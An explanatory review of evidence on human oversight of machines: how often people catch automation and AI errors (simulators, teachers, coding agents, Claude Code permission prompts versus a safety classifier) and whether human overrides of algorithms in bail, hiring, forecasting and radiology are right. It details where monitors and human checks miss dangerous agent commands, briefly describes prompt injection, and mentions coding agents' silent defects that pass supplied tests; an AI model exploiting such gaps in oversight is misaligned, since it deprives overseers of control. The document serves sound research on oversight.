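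Bridges and Clark report measurements from three chemical plants. A supervisor or engineer handed an operator a card that described an alarm, then timed the response. In the 98 drills they tabulate, nobody failed, and average times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes against limits of 10 to 30. If all the drills were equivalent, the true failure rate would probably be below about 3%. But each task had only 5 to 12 drills, and five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. The card also replaced the alarm, so the drills didn't test whether anyone would notice a real one. Bridges and Clark recommend doubling the observed failure rate to allow for the stress of a real emergency, but this adds no allowance when the observed rate is zero.

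Analysts without drill data can calculate a failure rate by multiplying a base rate of 1% by factors for stress, communication and so on. In one of Bridges and Clark's examples, a control-room operator asks a colleague outside to spray water on an overheating tank, and the calculated rate is 4.7%. If the operator can start the spray from the control room and watch it on video, the rate falls to 0.5%. This change should reduce failures, but the size of the calculated reduction depends on factors based partly on expert judgement.

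The dependence formulas have a similar origin. Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that much of their handbook's quantification was their own judgement, and hoped that "others will verify our speculations". Herberger and Boring show that the formulas can also break the laws of probability. In their example, the first event has a probability of 70% and the second has a probability of 4%. Even if the second happened only when the first did, its probability given the first would be 5.7%, but the low-dependence formula gives 8.8%. The conflict disappears only when the two events are equally likely. The formulas also cannot represent a first mistake that makes people more careful, though Swain and Guttmann observed that this often happens. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a newer model in which analysts trace how one failure changes the circumstances of the next action.

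An engineer can reply that a cautious convention is still useful. The limit of one credit stops a company from claiming that its operators almost never fail, and the conditions force it to look for a shared sensor it might otherwise overlook. At Hanford, the company completed the analysis and still missed the shared part, but an outside reviewer used the same conditions to find it.

The conditions have better support than the numbers. The tank example requires only that one broken sensor can silence an alarm, and the errors measured in the mammography data coincide far more often than expected by chance. Neither supports a particular figure, such as one in ten, for radiologists, judges or people who approve a software agent's actions. Getting one would require measuring how often these people fail when the machine has already failed, including whether they notice that something is wrong,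 a step the chemical plants' drills left out.

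## Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Operators have to notice that something is wrong before they can correct it, and the chemical plants' drills left out this step. In ordinary work it is often unclear when the machine was wrong, so most evidence on how often people catch errors comes from experiments in which researchers planted them.

### Early experiments in flight simulators

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automated routine was meant to detect malfunctions but sometimes missed one. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

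After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. Some of the constant routines were consistently unreliable, so trust built by a good record doesn't fully explain the difference. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Evidently they could see the failures, but they stopped looking for them when they had other work to do.

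Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published their experiment with the imperfect aid and the accurate gauges in 1999. Based on the error rates in Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), students with the aid caught about 59% of the events it failed to announce and 35% of its wrong directions. The 59% is generous because the experimenters counted any response to an unannounced event, even an incorrect one, as noticing it.

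Individual students differed a lot. In Skitka's report to NASA, nine of 39 students followed all six wrong directions and only one followed none. Students who thought the aid was wrong more often tended to follow fewer of its wrong directions (a correlation of −0.44). Suspicion may have helped them catch wrong directions, but the correlation could also arise because students who catch more wrong directions will remember more of them.

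Skitka then tested some remedies on another 144 students. Some worked in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. Some were told that they must verify every direction, and some saw the word "Verify" next to each one. None of this made a significant difference. Students who were told beforehand about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them did follow fewer wrong directions, on average 2.59 out of six instead of 3.84. But they were no better at noticing events that the aid had failed to announce. A likely reason is that a wrong direction gives the operator something to check, but nothing prompts them to look for an event the aid has missed.

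Professional pilots have made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots still shut down an engine, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Teachers, quiz questions and code

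More recent experiments test whether people catch errors by AI systems when they have fewer distractions. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. The fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, and teachers could work it out from a checklist that labelled each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers randomly varied whether the mark appeared to come from a colleague or from an AI system.

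When the mark they were shown was too low, the teachers' own marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the low one, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The study's headline result, a 22% larger gap, is based on this adjusted estimate. Without the adjustment, the gap would be about 14% larger. When the mark they were shown was too high, the label made no detectable difference.

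For the catch rate, the label's effect matters less than how much of the error remained under either label. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would be three points off, and the average gaps ranged from 1.4 to 1.9 points, so roughly half the error remained even though teachers only had to count to find the fair mark. Overgenerous marks survived more than harsh ones. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, writes that teachers returned the overgenerous marks to their fair level, but the average gap of 1.8 points for marks with the AI label contradicts this. Some teachers may have noticed the error and still thought that 2 out of 10 was unkind.

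The teachers deferred to the AI even though they rated it below a human colleague for fairness, competence and accountability. Megalokonomou told Dolan that their distrust hadn't made them more vigilant. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the label's effect to the AI's perceived ability. That explanation is less certain than the effect, because they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's, and they collected the ratings after the teachers had given their marks.

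Unlike many operators, these teachers had a way to find the right answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from over 420 people to questions on topics including general knowledge, long documents and deception. On 122 questions where the AI model GPT-5-mini had low confidence, people got 28.4% right on their own and 38.3% right when they saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. The model alone got 37.7%.

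Seeing the model's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly. The 5.3-point gain could be due to chance, but a real gain can't be ruled out, because the model was wrong on about 76 of the 122 questions, too few to detect a small improvement reliably. If the gain is real, it accounts for about a third of the overall improvement. The model's suggestions could still help people on the questions it got wrong, because its second suggestion was sometimes right, but people tended to fix on the first.

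Programmers who check an AI agent's code can at least run it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used a coding agent to write short functions. Some functions had a blatant defect that made the supplied tests fail. Others passed every test but had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement or appeared only with unusual inputs. Participants could read and edit the code, question the agent and try their own inputs.

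*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same experiment, with 36 participants. The participants were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks that would not have distinguished correct from incorrect code. Like the inspector with only a printout, they had no independent evidence, but they could have produced some by writing their own tests. If a function is supposed to average a list of numbers, for instance, running it on an empty list might expose a fault that the supplied tests don't cover. Mitchell and colleagues also think that reviewing an agent's output is not enough, and want people to supervise agents while the agents are working.

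### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Another recent trial comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the result. In manual mode, its coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve commands before running them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated classifier would replace most of these requests on several plans. The classifier blocks commands it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

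To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

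Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which makes it possible to fill in the whole comparison.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it let through. They never saw the classifier's verdict, so they can't have been deferring to it. The commands it missed were probably harder to recognise as dangerous. This is the covariance that Strigini and colleagues described for mammograms. A tester checking the commands that the classifier let through would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943.

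Anthropic sells Claude Code, and auto mode lets the agent work for longer without stopping, so the company benefits if people believe that permission prompts are a poor safeguard. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose company's database was at risk. The announcement gives no rate at which either the testers or the classifier refused safe commands in the trial, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones.

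The planted command is still much better evidence than another figure in the announcement, that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine, so the approval rate alone doesn't establish Anthropic's suggestion that many users click by reflex. The fall from 17% to 5% does suggest that testers formed a habit, provided that those who saw the dangerous command late were otherwise similar to those who saw it early.

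Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands manually may be doing riskier work.

In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. People may review those changes more carefully than the testers did in the trial, but the trial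 provides no evidence on that.

### Why better machines may be harder to check

Skitka's aid was wrong on 12% of events. Many machines are wrong far less often, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

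Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the same cancers in normal work than in the session. Part of the difference may have come from knowing that the session was a test.

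Some of this decline in catch rates may be sensible. Under Peh and colleagues' formula, a checker should demand stronger evidence of an error as errors become rarer. The operator with a 40% catch rate and a 3% spoil rate had a d′ of about 1.6. If missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct output, the threshold that minimises mistakes gives that operator the following catch rates.

| Machine's error rate | Best catch rate | Machine errors that get through, per 1,000 cases |
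|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 104 |
| 10% | 30% | 70 |
| 5% | 16% | 42 |
| 1% | 2% | 10 |

The operator can tell right outputs from wrong ones equally well in every row. With a machine that is 99% accurate, they should let almost every error through, because nearly all of their suspicions would be false alarms. Fewer errors get through overall only because the machine makes fewer.

This excuse doesn't hold when a missed error is much worse than a needless stop. If it is 99 times as bad, the best catch rate for the 99% accurate machine rises back to 79%. Refusing a dangerous command in Claude Code delays the user by a few seconds, while approving one could delete a database. The testers' 13.6% catch rate is therefore hard to defend as a rational choice of threshold, unless they reasoned that nothing in a test environment mattered.

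People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to lapses in attention. A better threshold would not help an operator whose attention has drifted from the search.

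Neither problem is easy to fix. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect particularly stubborn, and notes that drivers are also more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped people detect more rare targets was adding occasional bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also raised false alarms, as you would expect if it had only made people more willing to report a target.

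Adding checkers can make things worse. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which a tenth of the items were targets and people labelling them missed more than half of those targets. A majority vote missed more than a typical individual did. Voting improves accuracy only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If five people each independently miss 55% of targets, the majority will miss 59%.

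Operators may also lose the skill to recognise errors, as Bainbridge predicted in 1983. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined procedures that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced a system that marks suspected growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

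The review found no other direct evidence of this kind, and the study was not a randomised trial, so the patients or something else may have differed between the two periods. The study also measured how well doctors did without the system, not whether they caught what it missed. The two are probably related, since a doctor who has become worse at finding growths unaided is less likely to find one that the system hasn't marked. But doctors might search harder with the system off than with it on, or the reverse, and the study didn't test this.

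Finally, a machine may be better than the person checking it. Across all the questions Xu and colleagues used to compare the two, GPT-5-mini was right on 69% and a majority vote of people was right on 50%. The model was wrong on 31% of the questions, and people working alone had the correct answer to fewer than three in ten of those, or 8.9% of the total. If they had known exactly when to trust themselves, the combined score would have been about 78%. These were members of the public, and specialists would presumably have done better on the scientific questions.

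As a machine improves, its remaining errors also tend to be harder to catch. Xu and colleagues found that people struggled with many of the questions the model got wrong, and Anthropic's testers caught very few of the dangerous commands the classifier missed. If engineers remove the easy errors first, operators will catch a smaller share of those that remain, even if their ability and attention stay the same.

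### When people did catch errors

Machines don't always fail on cases that people find hard. Hidden Agenda, one of Xu and colleagues' sources, tests whether people can detect deception. People scored 83% on it and the model 82%, a difference of one question in 60, but people were good at recognising attempts to manipulate someone, while the model was good at recognising technical threats. An operator whose strengths differ from the machine's has a chance of catching its errors even if both are equally accurate overall.

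The prevalence effect isn't universal either. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones. It suggests that the task may have been fairly easy, since people made few errors overall. A machine error that is obvious at a glance may stay obvious when it is rare, provided someone looks.

Some professionals trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions less weight than they deserved. That should help them catch the AI's errors, but it will also lead them to reject some correct predictions. On average, the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but additional information about the patient did.

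Claude Code's users approve nearly every command, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for their approval. A plan is about what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does, and plans come up less often than permission prompts. A rejection doesn't always mean the user caught an error, since a user can dislike a workable plan.

In the clearest successes, people had evidence that could contradict the machine and were looking at it. This was true of Parasuraman and colleagues' participants when monitoring was their only task, and of the missile-warning officers in 1980. Evidence alone was not enough for Skitka's students, who had gauges that were never wrong, the pilots, who had five other indicators of fire, or the teachers, who had a checklist. The programmers made the effort to test the agent's code, but not in the places where it was wrong.

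The evidence here doesn't support Brown's confidence that people would catch every false alert. It does support the claim that operators catch some errors, but the share ranges from 5% of dangerous commands late in a session to 59% of the events that Skitka's aid failed to announce. A company that wants to credit its operators with a particular catch rate can't rely on one measured in another workplace.

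### What would settle the question

The missing experiment would have professionals do their normal work with a machine for months while researchers varied how often it was wrong, from perhaps one case in 10 to one in 1,000. Some professionals would have separate evidence, and others would have only the machine's output. A third group would work without the machine, to show which of its errors people could have noticed. The researchers would also have to count the correct outputs that people rejected, because anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything.

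Such an experiment would be large. Estimating a catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 machine errors, and a machine that is wrong once in 1,000 cases would make that many in about 100,000 cases. Researchers can plant errors to save time, but if they plant too many, errors stop being rare. Evans and colleagues kept cancers rare in their study by spreading 100 cases over nine months, and others could do the same with machine errors. The planted errors should be ones the machine has actually made, since a command a researcher wrote to look dangerous may be easier to spot than a genuine mistake.

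If the share of machine errors that operators caught did not fall as errors became rarer, the case for the human as a safeguard would be much stronger than it is now. If it fell only as far as the threshold calculation predicts, operators would already be making good use of what they see. They would need better evidence, and telling them to concentrate would achieve little. A steeper fall would suggest wandering attention or fading skill, and employers could then test whether shorter shifts or regular practice without the machine helped operators catch more errors.

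## When people overrule a machine, are they right?

An operator who suspects an error still has to decide whether to overrule the machine. Researchers who plant the errors themselves know at once whether an override corrected a mistake or introduced one. In a court or a hiring office, they may never find out, because the override can prevent anyone from seeing what would have happened without it.

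### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge orders detention instead. The override is a save if the defendant would have committed a crime, and a spoil otherwise. But nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done, so the court's records look the same either way. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because a case has a recorded outcome (a "label") only if someone's decision let the outcome happen. When the judge instead releases someone the algorithm would have detained, the court can see whether that person turns up for trial.

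Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large American city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges saw an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation before deciding. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from zero, if every defendant they detained would have committed misconduct, to 98%, if none of those defendants would have.

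To narrow that range, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's shift system, which assigned judges to defendants more or less at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of people, but some released little more than 70% of them and others over 95%. The closer a judge comes to releasing everyone, the closer the misconduct rate among those released comes to the rate for all defendants. The researchers fitted a line through the judges' results, extended it to a release rate of 100%, and so estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released.

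They repeated the calculation for defendants below each of several risk-score cutoffs, which gave the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at different release rates. They could then compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people, so a judge did not count as wrong merely for being stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct, 2.4 percentage points more than if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. An estimated 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random, though that figure is very rough, with a standard error of 14 points. The estimates also imply that the defendants the judges detained were less likely to commit misconduct than those they released, at roughly 9% against 16%. The estimates are uncertain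 enough that the detained defendants may actually have been more likely to commit misconduct, but not by a large margin.

Angelova and colleagues note that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants. But total misconduct would have risen from about 13 to nearly 15 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit it.

A person who overrides a machine may also be pursuing an aim that the machine's score leaves out. Angelova and colleagues tested some of the more likely aims. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on racial fairness, so the less accurate judges were probably not giving up accuracy to be fairer.

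However, judges seem to respond to how a decision will look. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences judges face for their decisions. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can presumably point to that advice if things go wrong.

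Outcomes are also missing in hiring, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. They measured the quality of a hire by how long the person stayed. In an early version of the paper, which covers 131 of the firms' locations, they report that the test made hires stay about 15% longer. To get round the missing outcomes, they compared managers who had similar pools of applicants. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations had worse hires on average.

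This comparison shows that managers who make many exceptions do worse than managers who make few. It doesn't show that every exception is a mistake, since a manager who made two well-founded exceptions a year would count as making few. Length of stay is also only one thing a manager might want from a hire. A manager who knowingly hired a fast learner likely to leave within a year would look like a poor judge of applicants by this measure.

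### Overrides that anyone can score

Sales forecasts largely avoid the selective-labels problem, because the sales figures arrive whether or not anyone changed the forecast. (A forecast that is too low can still leave a shop without stock, which holds down the sales it was meant to predict.)

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) covers about 66,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. Software predicted demand for each product, and staff could then raise or lower the figure. The manufacturers' staff changed 61% to 92% of their forecasts, while the retailer's changed about 9%. The errors below are percentages of actual sales.

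| Change | Software's average error | Average error after the change | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers raised the forecast | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers lowered it | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer raised the forecast | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Retailer lowered it | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

Lowering a forecast made it much more accurate, but raising one made it less accurate on average. Some of the manufacturers' increases overshot so badly that they pulled up the average error, even though the manufacturers' median error after an increase fell from 20.2% to 17.6%. Fildes and colleagues attribute the difference between increases and cuts to optimism, since people planning a promotion expect it to work.

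The size of the change also mattered. When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast by less than the typical amount, sales turned out higher than the software had predicted only 55% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 74% for larger increases. Small cuts were in the right direction 63% of the time and large ones 79%. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues concluded in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009) that larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it.

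*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) suggests that staff tend to make large changes to forecasts only when they have reliable information about a coming event, because senior managers may notice if a large change goes wrong. Many of the small changes seemed intended to show that someone had done their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings changed more of the forecasts early on the agenda, and approved later ones with little scrutiny once they were tired.

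This is close to the evidence on deliberate exceptions that Grove and Meehl found missing in 1996, but the size of a change only roughly indicates how deliberate it was.

Fildes and Goodwin report that the manufacturers' changes to forecasts reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points, and that a ban on raising forecasts would have increased this reduction to over 20 points. The second figure seems to be an average over only the forecasts that staff lowered, while the first covers all the forecasts they changed. Averaged over all of these, the ban would have reduced the error by about 9 points, still more than twice what the staff achieved.

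The retailer's increases look very inaccurate partly because its staff and the software were estimating different things. The software estimated the most likely level of demand, while the staff often wanted a level that demand would rarely exceed, so that shops wouldn't run out. If the software predicted 500 units, the staff might enter 550 as a safety margin, and a researcher who compared that figure with actual sales would record an error.

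The retailer's staff may not have served their other aim well, however. They had never worked out what risk of running out was acceptable, or checked whether their margins led to too much stock. The software was also a weak benchmark, because assuming that sales would stay the same as in the previous period gave more accurate forecasts than either the software or the staff.

### When the machine has the wrong data

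In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, which a model computed from official records about the family. A software fault gave the model some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the recorded values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores, so they could compare those the workers saw with those they should have seen. Their data cover 11,802 calls in which workers could choose whether to investigate.

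Most of the errors were small, but the workers' decisions followed the corrected scores more closely than the scores on their screens. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of cases with an understated score for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. When the corrected score put a child in the highest risk group, workers were about equally likely to send the case for investigation however low the displayed score was.

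They did less well with scores that were too high. The highest scores flagged a case for investigation, which went ahead unless a supervisor agreed to drop it. Workers and supervisors dropped cases flagged by mistake more often than flagged cases overall (43% versus 34%), but most of the mistaken flags still led to an investigation.

The corrected score is only a model's estimate, so De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what happened after a social worker visited the family. For displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with an understated score and in 15% of the others. This supports the workers' decisions to investigate, but it can't show whether they were right to drop the other cases, because no social worker visited those families. The decision to offer services is also another official's judgement, not a direct measure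 of danger to the child.

The workers did not necessarily recognise the scores as faulty. They may have given the score limited weight and decided mainly from what they already knew. They had heard the call, could look up the original records that the model had misread, and had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

The workers were like the inspector with a separate gauge, because the fault had damaged the model's copy of the data but not the records they could read. If a clerk had typed the wrong facts into those records, only the call would have given the workers a reason to disagree with the model.

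### When both look at the same picture

A radiologist and an AI system that read the same X-ray have much less separate evidence. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read the chest X-rays of 324 patients, and varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI predictions brought no improvement on average.

Selective labels are a problem here too, because doctors order further tests mainly for patients they suspect are ill. Some chest conditions also have no definitive test. The researchers therefore had five experienced chest specialists assess every patient and used their average judgement as the standard. This method labels every case, but it would miss any error the specialists shared with the radiologists.

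The AI agreed with the panel better than 78% of the radiologists did. When radiologists saw its predictions, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Their accuracy stayed the same on average because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. The AI also made radiologists who had been unsure more accurate, and those who had been confident that nothing was wrong less accurate.

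In Agarwal and colleagues' model, giving the AI's prediction too little weight cannot by itself make a radiologist do worse than if they had not seen it. The researchers attribute the harm to radiologists also mistakenly treating the prediction as separate evidence, although much of it came from the same features of the same image.

For example, suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 40%. The AI, responding to the same shadow, also gives 40%. If both relied only on the shadow, the chance is still 40%. If they had relied on unrelated evidence, it would be 80%, because each judgment would have multiplied the odds of disease by six. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will therefore be far too sure, and may order treatment for a patient they would otherwise not have treated.

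A perfect combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own reading would have beaten 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. So the radiologists had something to add, but not much, and this AI came from a model published in 2019. The researchers calculate that the best policy would give most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, and few to a radiologist who can see its prediction, unless training can correct the mistakes.

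Fact-checkers also overrule confident machines. Alex Moehring, one of the radiology researchers, describes a similar experiment with fact-checkers in an interview, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025). When the AI was very confident about a statement, fact-checkers who saw its assessment did worse than the AI alone would have. They sometimes overruled it even when it gave a 95% chance that the statement was true. If that 95% is accurate, the break-even rule would justify overruling the AI only on very strong evidence. Moehring attributes most of the fact-checkers' errors to overconfidence in their own information, whereas the radiologists' main fault was to undervalue the AI.

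### What the average of many experiments compares

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

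The second figure is a comparison with whichever did better, the person or the machine. In some experiments that was the person, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of adding a person to a machine. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one study, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Change from the better of the two | Change from the AI alone |
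|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −4 points | −4 points |

The average therefore understates what people add to a machine that is worse than they are, but it does measure what they add to one that is better. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination beat people by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better alone, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better alone. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's. For an employer with a highly accurate machine, the 0.54 shortfall is more relevant than the overall average.

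Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or other content on request. By 26 October 2026, the new analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The estimated shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so the true shortfall may not have grown.

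Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest, over 90%, can show whether people do better with AI, but not whether the two together do better than the AI alone. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the models it covers are probably much less capable than those now in use. If AI now outperforms people on more tasks, more tasks will fall into the group where the older analysis found losses.

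AI agents found the papers and extracted the results. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and warn that these were too small to rule out errors. The results vary widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular hospital or office.

In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task than when both worked on the whole task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for new experiments, because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

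### What the person knew

The people in the field studies and the radiology experiment had very different kinds of extra information.

| Who could overrule the machine | What they knew that it did not | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | Details of the charge, the defendant's circumstances and any warnings from court staff | 90% did worse than the algorithm |
| Hiring managers | Their impressions of the applicant | Those who made more exceptions made worse hires |
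| Manufacturers' forecasters, large changes | Often a promotion or another coming event | Right direction about three times in four |
| Manufacturers' forecasters, small changes | Often little or nothing | Right direction a little over half the time |
| Child-welfare workers | The call and the correct records | Investigated many cases that the score understated |
| Radiologists | Sometimes the patient's history | No average gain from seeing the AI's predictions |

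People did best when they knew a definite fact that the machine lacked or had got wrong, and that was clearly relevant to the outcome, as a promotion is to next month's sales. These cases most resemble Meehl's broken leg, whereas an impression of an applicant is more like the prisoner's remorse.

The machines also differed in quality, so better information can't be the whole explanation. The child-welfare scores were sometimes faulty and the retailer's software was poor, which left people many errors to correct. The bail judges, by contrast, were overruling an algorithm that predicted misconduct nearly as well as far more sophisticated algorithms. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give people the same extra facts and vary the machine's quality.

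The bail judges also had definite facts, and most of them used those facts badly. They usually decided before the hearing, from a short report that listed the algorithm's inputs and other details, such as whether the defendant was homeless. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a high-skill group, who were less certain to have done worse than the algorithm, and a low-skill group. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

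The researchers then built a statistical model that imitated each group's decisions using only the information available to the algorithm. The high-skill judges predicted misconduct better than their model did, which suggests that the extra details helped them. The low-skill judges predicted it worse than their model did, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

In a survey, the high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the low-skill judges on demographic factors such as race. Low-skill judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that arrest gave no information about the later defendants.

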